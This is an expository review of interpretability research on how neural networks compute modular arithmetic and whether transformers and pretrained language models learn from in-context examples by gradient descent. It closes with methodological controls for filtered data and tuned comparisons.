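*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Zhong and colleagues, who found the Pizza in networks without working attention. Its networks had no attention and were trained on a 31-hour clock, using many different learning rules. Every rule that led the network to generalise produced the same wave-based computation, and none produced the Pizza. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 throughout.

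The form of the input probably explains this. Fixed attention adds the two numbers' representations before they reach the neurons, whereas Sager and colleagues gave their networks the two numbers side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high distance irrelevance in networks with side-by-side inputs. These networks kept the positions of both numbers separate instead of forming a disc. So a high value can rule out the Pizza without showing that the network uses the Clock.

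Sager and colleagues also show that a good fit is weak evidence for either algorithm. Fitting the Clock's waves to artificial outputs from the pure Pizza formula explained 81% of the variance, as did fitting the Pizza's waves to pure Clock outputs. To tell the two apart, they added the Pizza's waves to a fit that already included the Clock's. This raised the share of variance explained by 0.19 for the artificial Pizza outputs, but by at most 0.0012 for their real networks.

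The learning rule changed the size of the circuit. With the study's standard rule, the computation was spread over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. Giving every neuron an equally strong learning signal raised the figure to 254. The way weight decay was applied also mattered. All six combinations of three learning rates and two strengths of weight decay produced a small circuit, with 53% to 63% of neurons in use, because all six applied weight decay through the learning signal. Applying it directly to the weights instead, as many researchers do, raised the share to 91% without any equalising.

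## Do transformers trained on regression problems run gradient descent?

Training can also shape how a network learns from the examples in its prompt, and a common proposal is that the network learns from them by gradient descent. This is hard to test because gradient descent is a family of procedures that differ in step size and number of steps. With enough freedom to choose both, researchers can make gradient descent resemble many other methods. They have mostly tested the proposal by training small transformers (the type of network behind language models, built from attention layers and MLPs) on an artificial task.

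In this task, each prompt contains several pairs of x and y, where x is a list of numbers and a hidden linear function determines y. If the function is y = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the prompt might give the pairs (1, 0) → 3 and (1, 1) → 1 and then ask for the y for (2, 1), which is 4. The function changes with every prompt, so the network must infer it from the examples. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the network improves at a task without any change to its weights.

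Several standard methods solve such problems. Gradient descent starts from a guess at the function's coefficients, usually zero, and repeatedly moves the guess in the direction that reduces the average squared error fastest. Ridge regression directly computes the coefficients that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. Newton-type methods also use the curvature of the error, meaning how quickly its slope changes, to choose the step length in each direction. First-order methods use only the slope, while second-order methods also use curvature.

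### Two methods with the same answer

Suppose that x is a single number, always 1 or −1, and that w is the estimated coefficient. The slope of half the average squared error at w = 0 is −(1/N)Σxy, where N is the number of examples. One gradient step from zero, with step size η, therefore gives

w = (η/N) Σxy

Ridge regression with penalty λ gives

w = Σxy / (N + λ)

The two agree exactly if η = N/(N + λ). The table shows the case where λ is 5 and the true coefficient is 10.

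| Examples | Ridge estimate | Step size that matches ridge | Estimate from one step with η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 95 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 8.0 |

Suppose a network runs ridge regression. If a researcher refits the step size η for each number of examples, one step of gradient descent will match the network perfectly every time, and she won't see that the network is running a different algorithm. If she fits η at 20 examples and keeps it fixed, she will see the difference, because gradient descent overshoots by 60% at 5 examples and falls 16% short at 95.

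A varying step size can still be legitimate. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) derives the best single gradient step for noiseless versions of this task in which x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The step size is N/(N + d + 1), where N is the number of examples. For d = 4 this is N/(N + 5), which again gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. So if researchers train a separate network for each number of examples, the step size should vary between networks as the formula predicts.

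It also matters whether the trained weights fix η or η/N. A simple attention layer adds up contributions from all the examples, so its weights can fix η/N. If training at 20 examples settles on η/N = 0.8/20 = 0.04, the same layer at 5 examples behaves as if η were 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. Its estimate would be 2, while ridge regression gives 5 and gradient descent with a fixed η gives 8.

### A single attention layer

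The best evidence for gradient descent comes from very simple networks. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, removed the softmax from attention (the operation that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1). What remains is linear attention, which can do the same arithmetic as a gradient step. After one step from zero, gradient descent predicts

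y_new = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

where xᵢ · x_new is large if the two inputs point in the same direction. An attention layer can compute this by comparing the new input with each earlier one, multiplying each earlier y by the result, and adding everything up. The researchers wrote down weights that do exactly this.

They then trained a single layer on problems with ten examples of ten numbers each, to see whether training would find those weights. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of gradient descent, and the two sets of predictions responded almost identically to small changes in the new input.

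The researchers' choice of step size makes the match between the network and gradient descent more convincing. They searched for the value that gave gradient descent the lowest error on a separate set of 10,000 problems, so they tuned it to solve the task rather than to imitate the network. They kept that value when they made the inputs larger or smaller than in training, and the errors of the two methods rose together. They also applied the layer's update repeatedly, although they had trained it to work in one step. Both methods quickly diverged, and multiplying both updates by 0.75 made both improve steadily for 50 steps. These shared failures are good evidence because nobody had adjusted gradient descent to reproduce them. The researchers also tested problems of several sizes, but the paper doesn't specify whether they repeated the search for each size.

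The weights provide stronger evidence than the predictions. In a parallel study, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues also constructed a transformer that runs gradient descent, and they showed that trained transformers perform as well as gradient descent. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, it isn't clear that training finds the weights of that construction. Training did find the weights of their own single-layer construction. After they rescaled the trained weights by one number, the weights visibly matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets produced a layer with the same error. The rescaling is harmless because multiplying one of the layer's matrices by a number and dividing another by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

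But the match depends on training with enough different problems. Layers trained repeatedly on the same 128 problems did not align with gradient descent, while layers trained on more than about 2,000 aligned almost perfectly.

### What the design already guarantees

Ahn and colleagues consider a restricted form of linear attention that compares only the x's and changes only the y's. They prove that such a layer always performs one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales and mixes the parts of the gradient before the step. This holds whatever numbers the matrix contains, so it holds even for an untrained layer, although a random matrix would give useless predictions. Finding preconditioned gradient descent in this kind of layer is therefore no evidence that training produced it, and the informative question is which matrix the layer learns.

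For a single layer, the paper drops the restriction and proves that taking one preconditioned gradient step, with a matrix suited to the data, gives the lowest possible training error. The matrix shortens the step more in directions where the inputs vary more, and shortens it in all directions when examples are few. For instance, if the inputs have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, the best multipliers are about 0.20 and 0.63 with ten examples, and 0.25 and 1 with unlimited examples.

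A proof of this kind has an advantage over a fitted match because it predicts the preconditioner before anyone looks at a trained network. But it describes the best solution, which training might not reach. Ahn and colleagues cite later work proving that training reaches the best solution in the single-layer case. For deeper networks, their own theorems mostly show only that the predicted solutions are points where training could stop, and they prove that there can be several such points.

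They therefore trained networks with three layers of the restricted form, on inputs with unequal variances. The learned matrices converged to the predicted shape in five runs. The comparison allowed one free scale factor per matrix, so it didn't test the predicted step sizes. The factor adds little freedom, because it multiplies all 25 entries of a matrix at once. The researchers also gave plain gradient descent a free scale factor, and it still didn't fit the learned matrices.

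### Deeper networks need a more flexible reference

When von Oswald and colleagues stacked several linear attention layers, the networks did better than the same number of gradient steps. The researchers could match them only with a variant they call GD++, which transforms the inputs before each step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

Here I is the identity matrix, X contains all the inputs in the prompt, and γ is a new free parameter. The transformation shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, which evens out the curvature of the error and makes gradient descent converge faster.

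A single η and a single γ were enough for a network that applies one layer twice, but for a network with five different layers, the researchers needed a separate η and γ at each layer, or ten numbers in all. This is a mild form of per-setting tuning. They trained the ten numbers to solve the regression problems, as they had trained the network, not to copy its outputs. Ten is also small compared with the network's 1,210 relevant weights (two 11 × 11 matrices in each of five layers).

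Still, the extra freedom weakens the claim, because a network with five differently tuned steps may have learned a method that works only for one kind of problem, rather than the general procedure of repeating one fixed step. The other evidence also weakened with depth. Averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the error for most training runs, and the predictions matched less closely on inputs far from the training range.

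The paper also reports that γ in the looped networks fell from 0.179 for 10 examples to 0.099 for 25, 0.056 for 50 and 0.029 for 100. The researchers read these values from the weights of separately trained networks. The method should produce such a decline, because XXᵀ is a sum over the examples and grows with their number.

These results are for linear attention, whereas ordinary transformers use softmax attention. A single softmax head could not match gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, because the second can cancel most of the distortion that softmax introduces in the first. Adding layer normalisation, another standard component, also reduced the agreement with gradient descent. The evidence is therefore stronger for these simplified networks than for networks built like language models.

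### The case for a second-order method

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a more realistic network, with 12 layers, ordinary softmax attention and the design of the language model GPT-2. Each x consisted of 20 numbers, and the network predicted y after each example, up to 40 examples. The researchers argue that the network learned something closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent.

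The method they use as a reference, iterative Newton, finds the inverse of the curvature by repeated correction. If the curvature is a single number s and the current estimate of 1/s is m, the next estimate is

m ← 2m − sm²

This squares the relative error, so an error of 50% becomes 25%, then 6.25%, then 0.39%. If gradient descent starts from the same error and halves it at each step, it needs seven steps to reach 0.39%, while Newton's method needs three. In this simple case, k iterations of Newton's method reduce the error as much as 2ᵏ − 1 steps of gradient descent.

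To see how the network progressed from layer to layer, Fu and colleagues trained a new output stage for each layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. For each layer, they then found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient descent steps whose errors were most similar to the layer's. They used the same two counts for a layer however many examples the prompt contained, and they kept the step size of gradient descent fixed.

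From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. A layer does a fixed amount of computation, so it is hard to see how it could carry out hundreds of steps in sequence.

The fitted step counts are themselves the evidence here, so the refitting is not a flaw. If the researchers had reported only the best similarity at each layer, the two methods would have been hard to tell apart. The table gives the similarity at four layers, with the best-matching number of steps in brackets. A similarity of 1 means that the errors are proportional. The table also includes conjugate gradient, which typically needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent but more than Newton's method.

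| Layer | Iterative Newton | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.929 (2) | 0.937 (1) | 0.870 (1) |
| 6 | 0.954 (10) | 0.957 (7) | 0.946 (50) |
| 9 | 0.993 (20) | 0.994 (37) | 0.986 (900) |
| 12 | 0.994 (21) | 0.994 (36) | 0.987 (1,250) |

Conjugate gradient matches the network at least as well as Newton's method in all four layers. Fu and colleagues reject it anyway because its step count grows too quickly from layer to layer. Gradient descent is also close in the later layers. Its low score in layer 3 may be partly due to the published grid of step counts, which jumps from 1 to 50.

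Another of their results shows that a high similarity can mean little. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network without attention, on the same task. Its predictions were much worse and didn't improve from layer to layer, and it behaved more like a method that processes examples one at a time. Yet its errors had a similarity of 0.920 with those of Newton's method, about the same as for the transformer's third layer.

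A badly chosen step size could not easily explain the slow progress of gradient descent. When steps are small, halving their size roughly doubles the number needed at every layer, so a different step size would change the counts, but they would still grow exponentially.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave the inputs a variance of 100 in ten directions and 1 in the other ten. Gradient descent is slow on such data because a step short enough to be stable in the steep directions makes little progress in the shallow ones. It needed about 2,000 steps, while the network's last layers still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as they had on easier data. The directions also changed at random with every prompt, so a fixed preconditioner learned in training, like the one Ahn and colleagues describe, would not have helped. The network seems to use the curvature of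 the examples in each prompt.

### How much the two sides disagree

These results are evidence against plain gradient descent in the 12-layer network, but they don't show that it uses Newton's method in particular. BFGS, another second-order method, also matched the network's progress at a steady number of steps per layer. So Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate *some* second-order method.

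They also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method, but their construction needs one layer for each iteration plus eight more, so 21 iterations would take 29 layers. The trained network has 12 layers and uses a different kind of attention. The proof shows that transformers can run a second-order method efficiently, but not how the trained network reached its answers. Nobody has matched that network's weights to a construction, as von Oswald and colleagues did for a single linear layer. The experiments measure a rate of progress, which several algorithms can share.

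The dispute is also narrower than the papers' titles suggest, because both sides have evidence that deeper transformers correct for curvature. Fu's team compared their network with plain gradient descent, which von Oswald's team had already found too slow to match networks with several layers. GD++ uses XXᵀ, which in linear regression is the curvature, up to a constant. Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitated iterative Newton and converged at a second-order rate. They take this as support for their own view, but one could as easily call it a refinement of the gradient-descent view.

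### A step size that depends on the prompt

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the single-layer result to ordinary softmax attention, using classification instead of regression. Each input was a point on a sphere, and its class depended on which of several hidden directions was nearest. They proved that a softmax layer can take one step of *kernel* gradient descent, which compares inputs by a similarity score that decreases with distance. They also trained single layers on the task and report that both linear and softmax attention used the solutions they had constructed.

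In the softmax version, the step size is different for every prompt:

η = c · N / Σ exp(xᵢ · x_new / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and c sets the overall scale. Once training has set these two constants, the formula determines the step size for every prompt, so its predictions can turn out to be wrong. The constants therefore don't allow the kind of refitting that made ridge regression look like gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that softmax attention outperforms linear attention on hard versions of the task because of both the changing step size and the shape of the similarity score.

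The formula stretches the meaning of gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent fits one model to the examples and uses it for every new input. Here the step size also depends on the new input, and shrinks when many examples lie close to it. One could equally describe the layer as taking a vote among the examples, with nearer ones counting more. No probe or intervention can decide between the two descriptions, because they refer to the same arithmetic. For their own single layers, von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge a similar equivalence between one gradient step and a statistical method called kernel smoothing.

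Gradient descent and a weighted vote differ only over several steps. The second step of gradient descent works on the errors left by the first, so a network that runs it should compute those errors, whereas a network that simply takes a weighted vote does not need them. Researchers could look for these errors between layers and change them to see whether later predictions shift by the amount that gradient descent requires. They would have to set the step sizes before making the change for this to be a real test.

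## Do pretrained language models learn from examples by gradient descent?

Researchers trained the transformers in the regression experiments to learn from prompts. A pretrained language model has been trained only to predict text, but it can also pick up a task from its prompt. After a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", it will often label the next one correctly. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposes that it does this by implicit *fine-tuning*. In ordinary fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model further on new examples, using gradient descent to change its weights. The paper argues that examples in a prompt have the same kind of effect without changing the weights.

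### A prompt as a change of weights

The argument starts from what gradient descent does to a layer with weights W. Each training example adds its input xᵢ, multiplied by an error signal eᵢ, to the weights. For a new input x, the layer then gives

(W + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ)x = Wx + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · x)

The last term has the same form as linear attention. So if we ignore softmax, attention to the examples in a prompt acts like a temporary change to the weights.

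The weak point in the comparison is the error signal, eᵢ. In gradient descent, eᵢ depends on how wrong the model was about example i. In attention, the layer computes the corresponding vector whether or not the model has made any prediction. Dai and colleagues call these vectors "meta-gradients" by analogy, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that they reduce any error.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general equivalence between adding examples to the prompt and changing the weights, which doesn't need linear attention. Suppose a weight of 4 multiplies an attention output that is 2 without the examples and 3 with them. The examples raise the result from 8 to 12, and raising the weight to 6 without them would do the same. Such a change always exists unless the attention output without the examples is zero. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive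 weight changes as gradient steps, but acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step. Like the proof by Ahn and colleagues, this one holds even for random weights, so it isn't evidence of what a model has learned.

### Four measures of similarity

The case for gradient descent therefore depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks. They ran each model without examples, with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the same examples. To make fine-tuning as similar as possible to in-context learning, they changed only two matrices in each attention layer and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt.

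They compared the two methods on four measures. The table gives averages over the six tasks, with baselines in brackets.

| Measure | What it compares | 1.3B model | 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (Rec2FTP) | The share of questions corrected by fine-tuning that the model also gets right with examples in the prompt | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Output similarity (SimAOU) | The directions in which the two methods change each attention layer's output | 0.186 (random change: 0.002) | 0.225 (random change: −0.001) |
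| Attention similarity (SimAM) | The attention that the last word of the question pays to the question's other words | 0.442 (before fine-tuning: 0.338) | 0.434 (before fine-tuning: 0.355) |
| Rank correlation (Kendall) | The order of the example words by how much attention they get | 0.193 (random order: 0.000) | 0.214 (random order: about 0) |

The two similarities are cosines, which are 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A fine-tuned model has no examples in its prompt to attend to, so for the rank correlation the researchers substituted a measure of how well its internal vectors for the question match those it had for the training examples.

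Recall is measured only on questions that the model gets wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. A method that always gave the right answer would score 100%, regardless of how it worked. With examples in the prompt, both models answered about 76% of all questions correctly on average, so recall of 86% or 89% is less impressive than it looks. In two of the six tasks, the smaller model's recall was slightly below its overall accuracy.

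The filter can also leave very few questions. On SST5, where the model picks one of five grades of sentiment, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 39.3% to 39.5%, a net gain of about two questions out of 1,101. The model's recall of 66.67% on this task could come from as few as three questions. Dai and colleagues describe no such filter for the other three measures, which average over all the test questions, whether the model answered them correctly or not.

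### Choosing examples and learning rates for each task

For each task, Dai and colleagues tried seven sets of examples and kept the one that gave in-context learning the highest accuracy. They then tried 36 learning rates for fine-tuning, from 0.0001 to 0.9, and again kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. For the smaller model on SST5, none of the 36 did better than using no examples, so they searched more finely and chose 0.00016. The chosen rates ranged from 0.00016 to 0.2, a factor of 1,250.

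The researchers tuned for accuracy, so they didn't directly select for similarity. But they tuned and measured on the same validation questions, and recall tends to rise with the accuracy of in-context learning. On CB, a task with only 56 questions, an accuracy near 57% has a standard error of 6.6 points. Even if all seven example sets were equally good, picking the best could by luck raise the measured accuracy by up to about 9 points on average.

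Even after this tuning, fine-tuning improved accuracy much less than putting examples in the prompt did. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 55% without examples to 64% after fine-tuning, but to 76% with examples in the prompt. For the larger model, the figures were 54%, 67% and 76%. If in-context learning were equivalent to this kind of fine-tuning, the two should have been about equally accurate.

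Dai and colleagues also report that a new kind of attention, modelled on a faster variant of gradient descent, raised average in-context accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7% in a small model. They take this as further support, but the change also gives recent words more weight, which they note is already known to help language models.

### Two unrelated changes with a similarity of 1/4

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a mistake in how Dai and colleagues calculated output similarity. They had scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting one from another.

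Let z be a layer's output without examples, z + r its output with examples in the prompt, and z + r′ its output after fine-tuning. Suppose r and r′ are random and independent. In high dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to each other and to z, so the cosine between r and r′ is about 0, as it should be for unrelated vectors.

Now suppose that |r|² = |r′|² = 3|z|². By Pythagoras, |z + r|² = |z|² + 3|z|² = 4|z|², so z + r is twice as long as z. After scaling, the change due to the prompt is

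(z + r)/(2|z|) − z/|z| = (r − z)/(2|z|)

In the same way, the change due to fine-tuning is (r′ − z)/(2|z|). Both now contain −z, and their cosine is

(r − z) · (r′ − z) / (|r − z| |r′ − z|) = |z|² / (2|z| × 2|z|) = 1/4

More generally, if both changes make the output k times as long, the same steps give a cosine of (1 − 1/k)/2. This is close to 0 for small changes, 0.15 for changes as long as z, and almost 0.5 for very large ones. The score therefore depends partly on the size of the changes, which in fine-tuning depends on the learning rate. A random direction doesn't contain −z, which probably explains why the random baseline stayed near zero.

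When Deutch and colleagues subtracted the outputs without scaling them, the average similarity over the six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They object that the attention similarity compares attention weights, which can be alike simply because both sets come from the same original model, so they compared the changes in those weights instead.

### The same scores in untrained networks

Deutch and colleagues then applied the corrected measures to networks that can't learn from a prompt. One had entirely random weights. Another kept the trained model's word representations and normalisation layers but had random weights elsewhere.

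| Corrected measure | Network | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output similarity | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| | Partly random | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| | Fully random | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention similarity | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Partly random | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| | Fully random | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

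The fully random network matches or exceeds the trained one in output similarity on four of the five tasks, so the original evidence from this measure was spurious.

The attention results are more mixed. The trained network scores higher on three tasks, by a wide margin on SST5, while the random networks score slightly higher on MR and about the same on CB. Deutch and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models score higher than trained ones is too strong for this measure. Their comparison also leaves out AGNews, a news-sorting task on which the trained model had its highest scores on both measures.

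Training seems to make the attention changes caused by examples in a prompt more like those caused by fine-tuning, but gradient descent isn't the only possible reason. Examples of film reviews could make a model attend more to words like "dull" and "moving", whether the examples are in a prompt or in the fine-tuning data.

### Updating one layer at a time

Deutch and colleagues also point out a basic difference in how information flows during prompting and fine-tuning. When a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights also depends on later layers, because the error is measured at the end and passed backwards. They therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next word and learns only from that prediction's error.

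The variant had a higher average corrected output similarity to in-context learning than ordinary fine-tuning (0.167 versus 0.102) and a higher corrected attention similarity (0.336 versus 0.267). It scored lower only on AGNews. The ranking reverses under the original attention measure, where ordinary fine-tuning scores 0.435 and the variant 0.283, so which procedure looks more like in-context learning depends on the measure.

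The corrected scores are still low, and the variant's advantage may come from its much larger gradients or from the learning rates, which Deutch and colleagues reused instead of tuning new ones. They caution that either could have affected the scores. The variant also beat the untrained networks on attention similarity, but those networks had gone through ordinary fine-tuning. A fair test would apply the variant to them as well.

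### Does the order of the examples matter?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue without relying on a similarity score that language models' learning from examples in a prompt isn't equivalent to standard gradient descent. If the two were equivalent, reordering the examples would affect both in the same way. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all examples before each step, so their order doesn't matter. But language models often change their answers when the examples are reordered.

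This is evidence against standard gradient descent, but Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues had trained on one example at a time, which makes order matter. Suppose an estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example in turn. It ends at 5 if the examples are 0 and then 10, but at 2.5 if they are 10 and then 0. If it moves halfway towards their average instead, it ends at 2.5 in either order.

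Shen and colleagues tested variants of gradient descent that depend on the order of the examples. They gave LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, eight examples in ten different orders. Its answers varied more across orders when the examples were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. But they fine-tuned it for 200 passes through the examples, checking it every 20, and found that sensitivity to order fell as training went on. They didn't measure the model after a single pass, which is what Dai and colleagues used and when order should matter most.

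### Can bad tuning hide an equivalence?

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B on four tasks, with one to eight examples. They fine-tuned for 200 passes at each of four learning rates and reported the results for every rate instead of choosing the best. They compared accuracy, the ten words to which each method gave the highest probability, and the probabilities of the words on both lists. The methods differed clearly on all three. On one task, they also tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and the gap hardly changed with size.

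Tuning can create false evidence against an equivalence as well as for it. Suppose a model takes one gradient step on its prompt, which moves a coefficient from 0 to 5 when the best value is 10. A researcher who runs gradient descent for 200 steps will get a value close to 10, see that it doesn't match the model's 5, and wrongly conclude that the model isn't doing gradient descent.

Some results suggest that something like this could have happened here. After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B got 49% right on SST2, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%. An answer counted only if the model ranked it above every other word in the vocabulary, so scores below chance were possible. With 512 examples, accuracy rose to 75%. The researchers attribute the low score to overfitting, meaning that the model fitted the few examples too closely to do well on new ones. The comparison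 shows that in-context learning differs from failed fine-tuning, but not whether gentler fine-tuning would have resembled it more.

Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with each other. Most pairs with different learning rates and training times had few top words in common, so by the same standard they wouldn't count as equivalent, even though both models in each pair were fine-tuned.

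With a single example, gradient descent nearly matched the accuracy of in-context learning on every task, but the learning rate that achieved this varied by task. Shen and colleagues see this as a sign that no single version of gradient descent is at work. This is a better argument than the gap in accuracy, because a fixed procedure shouldn't need refitting for every task. However, a search over four rates is too coarse to show that no single rate would work for every task.

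To reject every version of gradient descent, researchers would have to find the learning rate and number of steps that best match in-context learning, then show that even these settings fail to match it on new questions. Neither study did this, since Dai and colleagues tuned for accuracy and Shen and colleagues used the same few settings throughout.

### Tests on newer models

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) ran a similar test on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with one to four billion weights. (Two of the three also worked on the LLaMA-7B study.) They fine-tuned each model on the same examples they put in the prompt, until its error on separate examples stopped falling. Fine-tuning produced different activations from the prompt, especially in the middle layers. Accuracy was still sometimes similar. With four examples from a science quiz, the Qwen model scored 87.7% from the prompt and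 88.3% after fine-tuning.

They then trained models to reproduce, without the prompt, the activations that the prompt had caused. With four examples from SST2, the Qwen model trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 85.4% with the prompt and 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. So a permanent change to the weights can reproduce much of a prompt's effect, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce that change. This fits the algebra of Dherin and colleagues, in which every prompt is equivalent to some change in the weights, which need not come from gradient descent on the examples.

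Mishra and colleagues add that the two kinds of training changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because each change was confined to eight dimensions, and two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 2,000-dimensional space overlap by only 8/2,000, or 0.4%. The overlap between two runs of ordinary fine-tuning would be a more useful comparison.

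*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the idea to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers with scores. It relates learning from these prompts to policy gradient, a training method that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Several language models shifted towards the high-scoring answers and attended more to them, but the match with policy gradient is exact only under simplifying conditions. Any sensible way of using the scores would produce a similar shift.

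Researchers still disagree. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) calls the mechanism of in-context learning unclear and debated, while the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still presents the implicit fine-tuning account.

### Refuted and open claims

In-context learning in these language models is not exactly equivalent to standard gradient descent on the whole model, because the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not standard gradient descent. Nor does it exactly match the one-pass fine-tuning of Dai and colleagues, whose own accuracy figures for the two methods differ too much. In-context learning may still loosely resemble gradient descent, but the output similarity offered as evidence for this also appears in untrained networks.

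A different claim is that a language model contains a much smaller model and trains it by gradient descent, as the regression transformers seem to do. Deutch and colleagues stress that "gradient descent" means different things in the two claims, so evidence against one need not count against the other. Shen and colleagues tried to test the small-model claim by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, and again found a gap. But they chose the layers by educated guess and acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possibilities. They also fine-tuned to reduce the language model's own prediction error, whereas the small model might be reducing a different error.

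Shen and colleagues also object that the hand-built weights in the regression studies are mostly zeros, over 99.99% of them in some matrices, while LLaMA's weights are not. This objection is weak because rotating the coordinates in which a network represents its inputs can fill such matrices with non-zero numbers without changing what they compute. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

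These studies also suggest that the examples may mainly help a model recognise a task it already knows. Their tasks come from old public datasets, and a pretrained model may even have seen the test questions. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial languages. A prompt in an artificial language would be a fairer test of whether a model learns by gradient descent, since the model would have to learn the rules from the examples.

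## Which controls show whether a result comes from the filter or the tuning?

Deutch and colleagues showed that a similarity measure was misleading by applying it to untrained networks. This control detects measures that give high scores to almost any network. It doesn't show whether researchers kept only convenient data or tuned one probe more thoroughly than another, so those errors need other controls.

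### Bringing back the discarded data

The most direct check on a filter is to repeat the analysis on all the data, and then on the discarded data alone. If the effect is as large in the discarded data, the filter made little difference. If the effect disappears there, the finding applies only to the kind of data the researchers kept. The network may use the algorithm only on such data, or the filter may have created the effect.

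To find out whether a result comes from the filter or the tuning, researchers can apply the same filter to a network that lacks the algorithm. The table shows average effects in two invented cases.

| | All data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Network under study | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Comparison network, case A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Comparison network, case B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In case A, the filter triples the effect in both networks, so the rise from 0.4 to 1.2 is not evidence for the algorithm. The network under study has twice the effect of the comparison network with or without the filter, and only that twofold difference needs explaining. In case B, the filter picks out data on which the network under study does something the comparison network doesn't, though this could be something other than the algorithm.

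An average can also hide subgroups that behave differently, as it did for the chess head whose result reversed when the first two moves landed on different squares. Researchers should report large subgroups separately.

Researchers also commonly check a result by varying the filter's threshold. If an effect appears when they keep the hardest 10% of items but disappears at 8% or 12%, it is probably luck. However, a smooth trend across thresholds doesn't show that an effect is real. In the earlier example of 1,000 attention heads that had nothing to do with the task, a stricter threshold raised the average score even though the scores were due entirely to chance, and only a test on new data would reveal this.

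### Rerunning a study without its filters

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of this kind. It studies explanations of what language models do rather than of the algorithms inside them, but the same check works for both. An automated system finds an odd behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when two of the code's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed them "a" and "b".

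The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They then asked a second language model to predict which claims were true, with or without tools that read the first model's activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions.

Three filters had kept only claims that had a concrete mechanism, an effect that reappeared in a repeat experiment, and an edit that changed only one thing. For Gemma, these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294, or 29%. The filtering could have biased the result against the tools, since a concrete cause may be easy to guess from the conversation alone. But when Karvonen and colleagues used all 4,433 claims, the tools still didn't help.

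The rerun changed their second main result slightly. They had trained two models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. On the claims that passed the filter, both did about as well as a reference Claude Opus model. On all the claims, they beat it by 0.015 and 0.033, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first filter had hidden this small advantage mostly by removing claims with vague mechanisms.

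Even the full set of claims covers only behaviours that the screening model judged unexpected and that appeared in at least 30% of responses. Claims about edits that changed a behaviour's frequency by 15 to 50 percentage points counted as neither true nor false, so the rerun can't show whether the tools help with moderate effects.

### When test scores can't show what a filter does

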